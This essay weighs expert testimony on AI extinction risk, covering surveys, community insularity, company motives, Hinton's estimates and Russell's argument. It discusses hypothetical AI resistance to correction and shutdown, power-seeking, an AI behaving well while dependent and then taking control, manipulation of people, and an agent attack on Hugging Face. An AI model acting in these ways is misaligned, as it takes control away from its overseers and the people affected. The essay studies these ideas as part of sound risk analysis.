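Geoffrey Hinton is the expert most likely to have reasons of his own. After decades of trying to make computer models learn as brains do, he concluded in 2023 that digital systems might learn better. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it immediately, whereas people have to explain things to each other. That argument doesn't come from Bostrom. But when Hinton explains why such a machine might act against people, he says that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more control, which is Omohundro's argument. His opinion is therefore fairly independent evidence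 about how capable AI will become, but less so about what it will try to do.

Russell is a mixed case too, because he raised the question on his own but became worried only after reading Yudkowsky and Omohundro. The astronomer Martin Rees started further from their views than Russell did. In *Our Final Century*, he put Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Russell and Norvig's fourth edition now names him among those who are worried.

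The statements on AI risk give no reasons, so nobody can tell how most signatories came to their view. Even if they share a source, their agreement can still be evidence. Nearly every biologist got the idea of natural selection from Darwin, directly or through a teacher, but their agreement is excellent evidence because biologists have tested the idea for more than a century. AI researchers have had much less opportunity to test Bostrom's ideas.

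### The community around the concern

The people who work full-time on AI existential risk form an unusually close group. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors examined the group's career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that the group is a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, and the study of existential risk.

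Ahmed described the usual recruits on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Many had studied computer science, mathematics or physics, and they had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's posts. When Ahmed's team began work in 2022, the community was fairly small but had plenty of money from philanthropists and technology billionaires. She found most of the people she interviewed very earnest.

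Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of advanced AI. It belongs to a small circle of donors who also fund much of the training of new researchers. METR has recruited from the leading AI companies and from organisations in the same philanthropic circle. New members of the AI Alignment Forum, one of the main places where these researchers publish, have to earn the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. The article adds that some researchers live with, date and socialise with other members of the community.

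Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI. An article criticising the arrangements of its publisher's funder deserves more trust than it would if it came from a rival.

Close ties make dissent harder. A safety researcher who decides that the danger is small may lose a job, a funder and several friends, and will probably find other work. Nobody then counts them as an AI safety researcher, so the remaining group looks more united than it would if everyone had stayed.

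The group is less uniform than this might suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts. Many said the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than he expected and found the field split on many important questions. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the field's enthusiasm for one popular line of research "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. These examples don't disprove groupthink, but they do show that members can disagree in public.

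### "Every field is built this way"

The natural reply is that all research communities have funders, training schemes, favourite books and members who marry each other. Transformer concedes that none of this is unique to AI safety, and notes that academics have a name for the problem couples face in finding two jobs at one university. Ahmed herself, asked whether the community was distorting institutions such as think tanks and grant programmes, answered that it was using them as they were designed to be used. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, lists mentoring schemes, institutes, conferences and funders, as an invitation to any young discipline might. One of the funders is the British government's AI Security Institute, so not all the money now comes from philanthropists worried about AI.

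This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the community is a conspiracy, but it doesn't make the members' opinions any more independent. AI safety also differs from most other fields in that people mostly enter it because they already think the danger is serious, whereas a student can become a chemist without a view on any disputed question in chemistry. Similarly, philosophers of religion are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, but few people take this as strong evidence that God exists, because believers have more reason to choose the subject.

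Other fields also have checks that AI safety has partly given up. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats a worry from Ahmed and colleagues' study that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and could become a monoculture. The paper proposes a code under which researchers would publish their materials and let outsiders challenge them. Some members also worry that, as *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes, newcomers can be confused by the arguments and still come away believing the conclusions. Their agreement raises the number of endorsements without adding any evidence.

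### Field's survey of who knows what

The community's own explanation for why other AI researchers worry less is that they haven't learned the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to check this. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 PhD students and 20 of his LinkedIn connections. He also wrote to safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that was supporting his research. About 10% replied, giving him 111 respondents.

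Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), the figures were 23% and 58%. Even for the alignment problem, a third had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

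He then asked for agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These five best separate the two outlooks he found:

| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
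| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the others. Field calls their view "AI as a controllable tool" and the opposing view "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Respondents didn't split cleanly between the two views. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth of the sample must have thought both.

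The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety ideas. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but his data are too weak to support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought that we can always switch AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest, but that 15% is only three or four people.

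A handful of safety researchers may explain most of the correlation. The averages Field reports for them are all consistent with a group of seven, about 8% of those who finished. They were about 1.5 standard deviations less inclined than everyone else to call the risks overstated. If they were also 2 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, a reasonable guess for people who work on the subject, these seven would by themselves produce a correlation of about −0.08 × 0.92 × 1.5 × 2 = −0.22. This is p(1 − p) times the product of the two gaps, where p is the group's share of the sample. Familiarity might therefore make almost no difference among the other respondents. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would test this.

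Knowing the vocabulary is also probably not the same as knowing the arguments. Most of the sample didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what the idea predicts. Sceptics could also make Field's argument in reverse, attributing concern to unfamiliarity with ordinary machine learning, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with it.

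### Does learning the arguments cause the worry?

Even a strong correlation between knowing about AI safety and worrying about AI would have two possible explanations. Researchers might learn the arguments and find them persuasive, in which case the low estimates of researchers who haven't studied the question deserve less weight. Or researchers who are already worried might be more likely to read about AI safety, in which case those who know the most about it are no better a guide than anyone else.

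Field's survey included a small experiment on this. He randomly gave respondents one of four short readings: an essay by Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED news story that didn't mention extinction. Respondents rated Russell's piece most favourably, but none of the readings changed opinions by a statistically significant amount.

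That is weak evidence against persuasion. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and comparing the final answers of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about a full point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but five minutes is too short to learn a field. The 2023 project by Rosenberg and colleagues is stronger evidence, because its sceptics barely changed their views after many hours of study. Selection therefore seems the better explanation for why safety researchers are so much more worried than others. However, these sceptics already had firm opinions, and the arguments may work better on people who don't.

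A better study would recruit PhD students in machine learning who have no settled view, pay them all, and randomly assign them to a term's course. One group would study the case for AI existential risk, another the best sceptical writing, and a third an equally demanding course on something else. The researchers would test everyone's understanding and record their credences before the course, just after it and a year later. Detecting a shift of about a third of a point on Field's scale would require roughly 175 students per group. Without the sceptical course, a large effect from the course on risk could just mean that students believe whatever they have most recently read. Training programmes such as MATS, which rejects most applicants, could run a cheaper version by choosing among borderline candidates by lottery, but this would measure the effect only on people who already wanted to join.

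### Are the warnings marketing?

Companies have at least two possible reasons to exaggerate the risk. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which helps attract investors. Safety rules also cost money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Transformer adds a subtler version, in which companies warn that the technology is dangerous and then say they must build it quickly, before somebody less responsible does.

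Warnings about extinction have not followed the pattern we would expect if fear sold AI. The people with the most AI to sell should have warned the loudest, but in 2023 and 2024 most leaders of the largest technology companies played down the risk, although the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were on record about it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, said in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. The warnings should also have grown with sales, but Sam Altman's became milder. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By late 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct.

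Transformer's reporting from inside OpenAI also fits the marketing theory badly. A former researcher said that many communications, policy and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. Another said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than discussion of the downsides. If fear were good for business, these staff would presumably have approved more discussion of the downsides.

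The suspicion about rules has more support. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create a licensing system for powerful AI, which would have suited a company that could easily get a licence. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California safety bill aimed at the most expensive models, which large companies build. We would expect this pattern from companies that support rules for others but not for themselves. It doesn't show that their leaders are lying about the risk, since an executive who feared AI would also prefer rules that burden his rivals more than him.

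Suppose there is an even chance that a chief executive would issue a warning whatever he believed, and that he otherwise behaves like the expert in the earlier example, who endorses the claim with probability 0.6 if the risk is serious and 0.3 if it isn't. He then warns with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.65 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.23. His warning would raise a listener's credence from 5% to about 6%, whereas the disinterested expert's would raise it to 9.5%. If he were certain to warn in any case, the credence would stay at 5%. Discovering a selfish motive behind a warning is therefore a reason to return to the credence one had before hearing it, not to conclude, as people often do, that the danger isn't real.

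### Motives for denial

Researchers also have reasons to play the danger down. Their salaries may depend on AI companies, regulation could hamper their work, and few people like to think that their life's work might kill people. Tech Policy Press's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* discusses a journal issue that includes Ahmed's study. The issue's editors argue that the wealth and power of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish.

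If money were the main cause of denial, researchers in industry should be clearly more dismissive than academics. Field's table shows little sign of this. Industry respondents were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated, but also slightly less likely to think that people can always switch AIs off. Only about 14 respondents worked in industry, so differences of 0.3 points could easily be chance. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also suggests that doubts can be sincere. In that survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and when researchers were asked for their greatest worry about AI, 5.1% named hype, more than named existential risk.

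Reputation has probably mattered more than money. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the community of researchers focused on existential risk as "very fringe". An academic who voiced the worry in 2010 risked looking like a crank. Speaking up was therefore good evidence of sincerity, and silence was only weak evidence that someone was unworried. The risk to reputation has since fallen. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and students now ask for courses on the subject. Russell's public statement of worry in 2013 is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the same statement from a new professor today.

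### Hinton leaves Google

The legal rule on statements against interest is useful here. American courts usually refuse to hear second-hand testimony because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. They make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's own money or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 comes close. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. When some readers took this as an attack on Google, he replied that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how it affected the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

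Hinton resigned from Google before speaking out, which he would have had no reason to do if he had been advertising its products. He also suggested that the achievement that made him famous might have been a mistake, and he would hardly have said that to protect his reputation. But the financial sacrifice was modest, since he was 75 and already wealthy, and he said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Leaving also removed a conflict of interest and brought him a very large audience.

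So Hinton almost certainly meant what he said. But even when a court admits a statement against interest, the jury can still decide that the speaker was mistaken. Most people who disagree with Hinton think he is mistaken, and his resignation from Google is no reason for them to change their minds about whether he can foresee what superintelligence would do.

### How far to discount each side

Shared sources weaken endorsement as evidence more than anything else. Once a handful of people with partly separate reasons have endorsed the risk, further endorsements add little unless the new people have tested the arguments. Sceptics have shared sources too, since they often repeat that superintelligence is far off or that engineers need not build in a drive to dominate. Nobody has traced the history of those arguments as carefully, so it is hard to say whether sceptics are more independent than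 endorsers.

Selection is a strong reason to discount the near-unanimous worry of safety researchers. It is a much weaker reason to discount AI Impacts' surveys, which invite people regardless of their interest in the subject. AI research as a whole may also select for people who find the danger easy to dismiss, because people who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone have a good reason not to spend their careers building it.

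Executives' public statements are almost no evidence in either direction because of the executives' interests. Interests are a much weaker reason to discount the opinions of academics who have no product to sell and no job in AI safety. These academics disagree with each other about as much as anyone else does.

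## Does expert opinion still count once the arguments can be examined?

Stuart Russell has published his reasons for worrying about superintelligence, and a short version takes about ten minutes to read. Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that an expert's eminence matters very little to someone who has read and understood the expert's argument.

He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should trust the geologist far more. But suppose that both then set out full technical cases, that the cases are equally good, and that the references check out. The geologist now has a small advantage at most. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

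P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Expert opinion adds no further evidence once the arguments are known, if true claims tend to have good arguments behind them and those arguments are what persuade experts. An expert's belief is then a sign that good arguments exist, and someone who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign. Statisticians call this screening off. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time when it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, whether or not it is night.

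Six years later MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was advertising the textbook's coverage of its ideas. By his own reasoning, that could help only people who hadn't fully worked through the argument.

### Readers who can't fully judge an argument

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can do without authority altogether, because a good expert is more likely to know about counterevidence, and because judging a step in an argument can require intuition that takes thirty years to develop. He also assumes a listener with enough technical knowledge to follow the argument.

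An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A reader initially thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. The claim is 80% likely to be true if the argument for it is good, and 20% likely if the argument is bad. An expert who studies the argument endorses it 90% of the time if it is good and 20% of the time if it is bad. The reader also studies the argument and thinks it is good.

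| How often the reader can tell a good argument from a bad one | Credence after reading | If the expert then endorses the argument | If the expert then rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% of the time | 74% | 79% | 52% |
| 70% of the time | 62% | 75% | 34% |
| Half the time (guessing) | 50% | 69% | 27% |

The top row is Yudkowsky's equation. In the second row, even a very good reader should care about the expert's verdict, but mostly if it is negative. An endorsement adds 5 points and a rejection takes away 22, because the reader already expected the expert to agree. So someone who finds Russell's argument convincing has more to learn from a sceptic who has studied it than from another researcher who endorses it. (The table assumes that the reader and the expert make unrelated mistakes. If both would miss the same flaw, the expert's verdict is worth less.)

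Another difficulty is that published arguments are rarely complete. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people still rely too much on authority when they can partly judge the arguments for themselves. A much later commenter thought people now rely on authority too little, because popular cranks debate better than most experts and a partial check can easily miss the one flaw that invalidates an argument.

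The counterarguments may also not exist yet. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of people in the early and mid-2000s who expected AI to become superhuman very suddenly. They had not addressed many of the reasons to expect a slower change. Other people published those reasons later, and a number of readers changed their minds. Someone who had understood everything available in 2005 would still not have known all the arguments.

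### The case for deferring

In 2005 the philosopher Michael Huemer questioned whether it is responsible to think for oneself about controversial issues. A person can accept the experts' conclusion, weigh the evidence personally, or give up on finding an answer. Teachers of critical thinking recommend weighing the evidence, but Huemer argued that the other two options are usually better ways to gain true beliefs and avoid false ones, since an amateur who disagrees with the experts is more likely to be wrong than they are.

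Deferring to experts is good advice about whether a medicine works, but it gives little help when the experts disagree, as Lackey said of treating them as authorities. Suspending judgment is sensible for someone who only wants to avoid false beliefs, but a minister still has to sign or reject a bill.

Philosophers have also debated what experts themselves should do when an equally able colleague disagrees. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. Adam Elga similarly argues that you should give someone's view the same weight as your own if, before the disagreement, you would have judged them as likely to be right as you are. Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the original evidence. If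 one friend calculated correctly, the bill still supports that friend's answer after the two disagree.

Kelly's position is closer to Yudkowsky's, but it is hard to apply because the friend who made the mistake also feels sure of the answer. The friends can check a restaurant bill with a calculator, but Hinton and LeCun have no comparable way to check their views on extinction, which strengthens the case for each moving towards the other.

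Elga thinks that people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about so many related questions that they don't regard each other as equally reliable on the subject. AI researchers could make a similar argument, because those who disagree about extinction often also disagree about how well current systems understand the world. Each side can therefore decline to treat the other as equally reliable. Even when this is justified, it is a convenient excuse for ignoring critics.

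### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton does adjust his estimate towards those of people who disagree with him, at least in public. In 2024 he said that he put the existential threat above 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking account of everybody he knew, he gave 10 to 20%, the range journalists usually quote. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page for a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, quotes only the figure above 50%. Both figures are accurate, but the higher one is his own estimate before he takes other people's opinions into account.

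Hinton's higher figure is his independent impression, the probability he would give before adjusting for what others believe. His lower figure already includes other people's opinions, so anyone who averages it with theirs counts those opinions twice.

Suppose that three experts have independent impressions of 60%, 6% and 6%, which average 24%. Before answering a survey, the first expert adjusts her answer to that average, while the other two report their own impressions. The survey then records 24%, 6% and 6%, which average 12%. The two lower impressions are counted twice, once in their holders' answers and again in hers, and her own impression has a weight of only a ninth in the survey average instead of a third.

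If all three adjust to 24%, the average is correct, but the median rises from 6% to 24%. The three also appear to agree perfectly, even though their impressions differ by a factor of ten.

Surveys should therefore ask experts what they would believe if they set aside other people's views, and separately what they believe after taking those views into account. The second answer is useful to someone who wants one expert's best judgment, but only the first is suitable for averaging. AI Impacts' extinction question doesn't specify which of these probabilities respondents should give, so nobody knows how many had already adjusted theirs. Asking for the first would remove one source of double counting, although the answers still wouldn't be fully independent, because respondents would have read the same books.

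Hinton's more recent statements are even harder to average. When the BBC asked him in September 2026 about a warning of more than a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade, he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he added that it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. He was reacting to someone else's number, so his 10% and the original 10% are not two separate estimates. TechSpot reported that on another occasion he called his 10 to 20% "just a wild guess".

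Nvidia's Jensen Huang complained that Hinton's figure for AI risk isn't scientific just because a scientist said it. In a Guardian interview that the Chinese news site ifeng reported in October 2026, Hinton replied that he wasn't making a prediction. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into. Huang is right, but his point is no reason to think the true risk is small. And if Hinton intends the figure as a warning rather than a measurement, analysts shouldn't treat it as a data point.

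### Russell's argument, one premise at a time

A reader who wants to rely less on Hinton's numbers can examine Russell's reasons instead. His argument about machines with fixed objectives, which also appears in the fourth edition of the textbook, has four premises:

1. Developers build machines that pursue a fixed objective supplied by people.
2. People can't specify that objective completely and correctly.
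3. A capable machine with the wrong objective will resist correction.
4. Machines will become capable enough for their resistance to succeed.

In IEEE Spectrum, Russell concludes that AI research could be catastrophic if it succeeds in its current form. A lay reader can check some of this and has to take the rest on trust:

| Premise | What a lay reader can check | What still rests on testimony |
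|---|---|---|
| Machines have fixed objectives | That AI textbooks have long described machines this way | Whether modern language models pursue a fixed objective in the relevant sense |
| People can't specify objectives correctly | How hard it is to write an instruction with no harmful loopholes | Whether training on human feedback gets round the difficulty |
| A capable machine will resist correction | That being switched off would defeat almost any goal | Whether real systems reason and act like the machine in the argument |
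| Its resistance will succeed | Very little | Nearly everything, including how capable AI will become |

Readers can follow one of the main disputes about resistance to correction without technical training. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell answers that the program might understand this and still have no reason to stop, because nobody included those problems in its objective. He is right that understanding a harm is different from caring about it. But agreeing with him doesn't settle whether developers can train a machine to care, which is a technical question.

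Some evidence is harder to check than it looks. Russell says that social media algorithms designed to get more clicks learned to change users' preferences and make them more predictable, with disastrous results for democracy. Many readers will recognise this from experience, but Scott Alexander, who mostly agrees with Russell, cites studies in his *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* that found no sign that social media use increased support for right-wing populism, or that YouTube's current algorithm tended to radicalise viewers. Readers can see for themselves that an algorithm might manipulate people to get clicks, but they need researchers to find out whether it did.

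Incidents and tests now provide direct evidence about part of the argument, so the public depends less on experts' forecasts. For example, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is evidence about whether real systems stay within the limits people set for them.

### How Russell treats his colleagues

Chapter 6 of *Human Compatible* is about people who reject the argument. Russell writes that reasonable objections may exist but that he has yet to see one. He collects the worst objections under the heading "Instantly regrettable remarks" and attributes them to well-known AI researchers he doesn't name. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will.

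These are bad arguments, and Russell refutes them easily. Eminent people can say silly things about AI risk, which is a reason not to defer to them automatically. But the sceptics could still be right, because any popular position has some bad arguments in its favour, and a critic who collects those tells us little about the best ones.

The chapter also has a section called "We're the experts", about people who claim that only the ignorant worry. Russell points out that a *Popular Science* article claiming that AI researchers "know better" than Bill Gates relied on four researchers, all of whom had said in their interviews that long-term safety was important. He objects that attacking the people who raise a concern doesn't refute it. But he then defends those people's credentials, listing Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky as plainly qualified to discuss AI and citing Alexander's list of worried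 researchers. This is a fair answer to the claim that no expert worries, but it is still an appeal to authority.

Russell also explains some of his opponents' views by their motives. A report from Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* said that superhuman robots were probably not possible. He complains that it gave no evidence, and suspects that its authors were instinctively defending their field. He may be right about their motives, but sceptics explain worried researchers' views in the same way, and neither explanation helps a reader judge whether superintelligence is possible.

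In his summary of the debate, he holds sceptics to a high standard, saying they have failed to explain why superintelligent systems "will necessarily remain under human control". Nobody could prove that, and sceptics don't need to. Someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that people will keep control can reasonably call the danger unlikely while admitting it is possible.

Alexander defends Russell's impatience on the grounds that Russell's claim is modest. Russell argues only that AI will eventually become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that this may be worth worrying about. Many of the objections in the chapter do fail against such a weak claim. But then chapter 6 mainly supports researching the problem, and gives little guidance on whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

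Alexander also values *Human Compatible* as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now think AI safety deserves a book. People can use the book as an endorsement or as an argument. Those who read it carefully should rely mostly on the argument, and shouldn't then add the full weight of the endorsement as though it were new evidence.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's favourite example of expert error comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's Times, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Dafoe and Russell used the story against Oren Etzioni in 2016, and in *Human Compatible*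 Russell concludes from it that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy.

The story shows that a leading expert can be confidently wrong about what his own field will make possible, and that the error can come to light very quickly. Anyone who puts the chance of superintelligence at zero because a famous researcher called it impossible should reconsider. (Russell does exaggerate when he says that Szilard essentially solved the problem in a day. Szilard had the idea in 1933 but did not demonstrate the crucial reaction in uranium until 1939.)

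One case can't show how often experts make this mistake. If eminent scientists had dismissed 200 technologies as impossible, and each dismissal had only a 1% chance of being wrong, there would still be an 87% chance of at least one error like Rutherford's. Writers would keep retelling that error because it makes a more interesting story than a correct dismissal, such as physicists' dismissal of cold fusion in 1989, which has so far proved right.

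The story of Rutherford and Szilard doesn't favour amateurs over experts, since both men were physicists. Rutherford was wrong about whether people could release atomic energy, which is a different question from whether it would destroy them. His mistake is a reason to doubt sceptics who say that superintelligence is impossible, but it is much less relevant to those who think it is possible and that people will control it. If the lesson is that eminent people can be wrong, it also applies to Russell and Hinton.

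### The sceptics' best argument

Some sceptics accept that superintelligence is possible. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, responded to the 2023 extinction statement by asking what would have to happen before AI could kill everybody. Three of its four writers work at Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and the fourth is a vice president at Google, so they know the field as well as many of the signatories do.

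Their best argument is that AI depends on people to mine the metals, build the chip factories, run the power stations and lay the cables. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and want to keep humanity alive, much as humans need the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only if machines had taken over the entire supply chain. That would take a long time, partly because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Each major step would also be a visible "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Governments can therefore concentrate on harms that are already happening, and treat extinction as a priority if machines start to reach those checkpoints.

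A lay reader can judge much of this argument, because it concerns mines and factories rather than machine learning. It is a good reason to doubt that an AI acting for its own purposes would deliberately kill everyone soon. Richards and colleagues also respond to a common argument on the other side, that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They point out that even plants probably helped cause a mass extinction, in the Devonian period, by changing the atmosphere.

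The best reply is that AI's dependence on people is temporary, and companies are paying to end it. Each checkpoint is also a commercial success for somebody, so people may celebrate it instead of intervening. A system would have a reason to cooperate while it needed people, so we could infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do afterwards. The argument from dependence also covers only extinction. An AI that needed workers could keep them alive while taking every important decision away from them, which would still be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

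Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. They propose investing in public education and in technology to counter manipulation, as companies do against phishing. That seems a weak defence against an AI far more persuasive than a human fraudster.

The checkpoints are still a useful idea, but they work only if someone is watching for them and has decided beforehand what to do. How early to start preparing depends on how long the preparations would take. Russell argues this with the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, since nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing for it. Richards and colleagues support some research on existential risk, so they disagree with Russell mainly about how much of the world's limited attention it should get.

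### What a decision-maker can do

An official who can't tell which experts are right can still work out how much they must trust each side to justify a decision. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and a cheap precaution is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%. The official should take the precaution if the worried expert's figure has more than about a 5% chance of being right. An expensive precaution that is worth its cost only if the risk is above 10% requires about a 50% chance. Officials who disagree about which expert to believe might easily agree that the worried one has more than a 5% chance of being right.

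This method needs a finite estimate of the harm. If the official treats extinction as infinitely bad, every precaution with the slightest chance of helping counts as worthwhile, and the sceptic's opinion can't affect the outcome. Richards and colleagues rightly reject that reasoning, comparing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad.

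Officials should also ask each expert how likely a catastrophe is with the precaution and without it. Yudkowsky and Soares dislike single probabilities of doom because they don't show whether an expert thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or that it can but won't. That difference can reverse the advice officials take from the estimates. If one expert thinks a precaution would reduce the risk from 20% to 19%, and another thinks it would reduce it from 2% to 0.2%, the less worried expert expects almost twice as large a reduction.

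It also helps to ask experts for a credence in each premise of Russell's argument instead of one figure for the conclusion. If they agree that people can't specify objectives perfectly but disagree about whether trained systems will resist correction, the official can pay for tests of resistance. The experts should say beforehand which results would change their minds, and by how much, because afterwards both sides will be tempted to say they expected the results.
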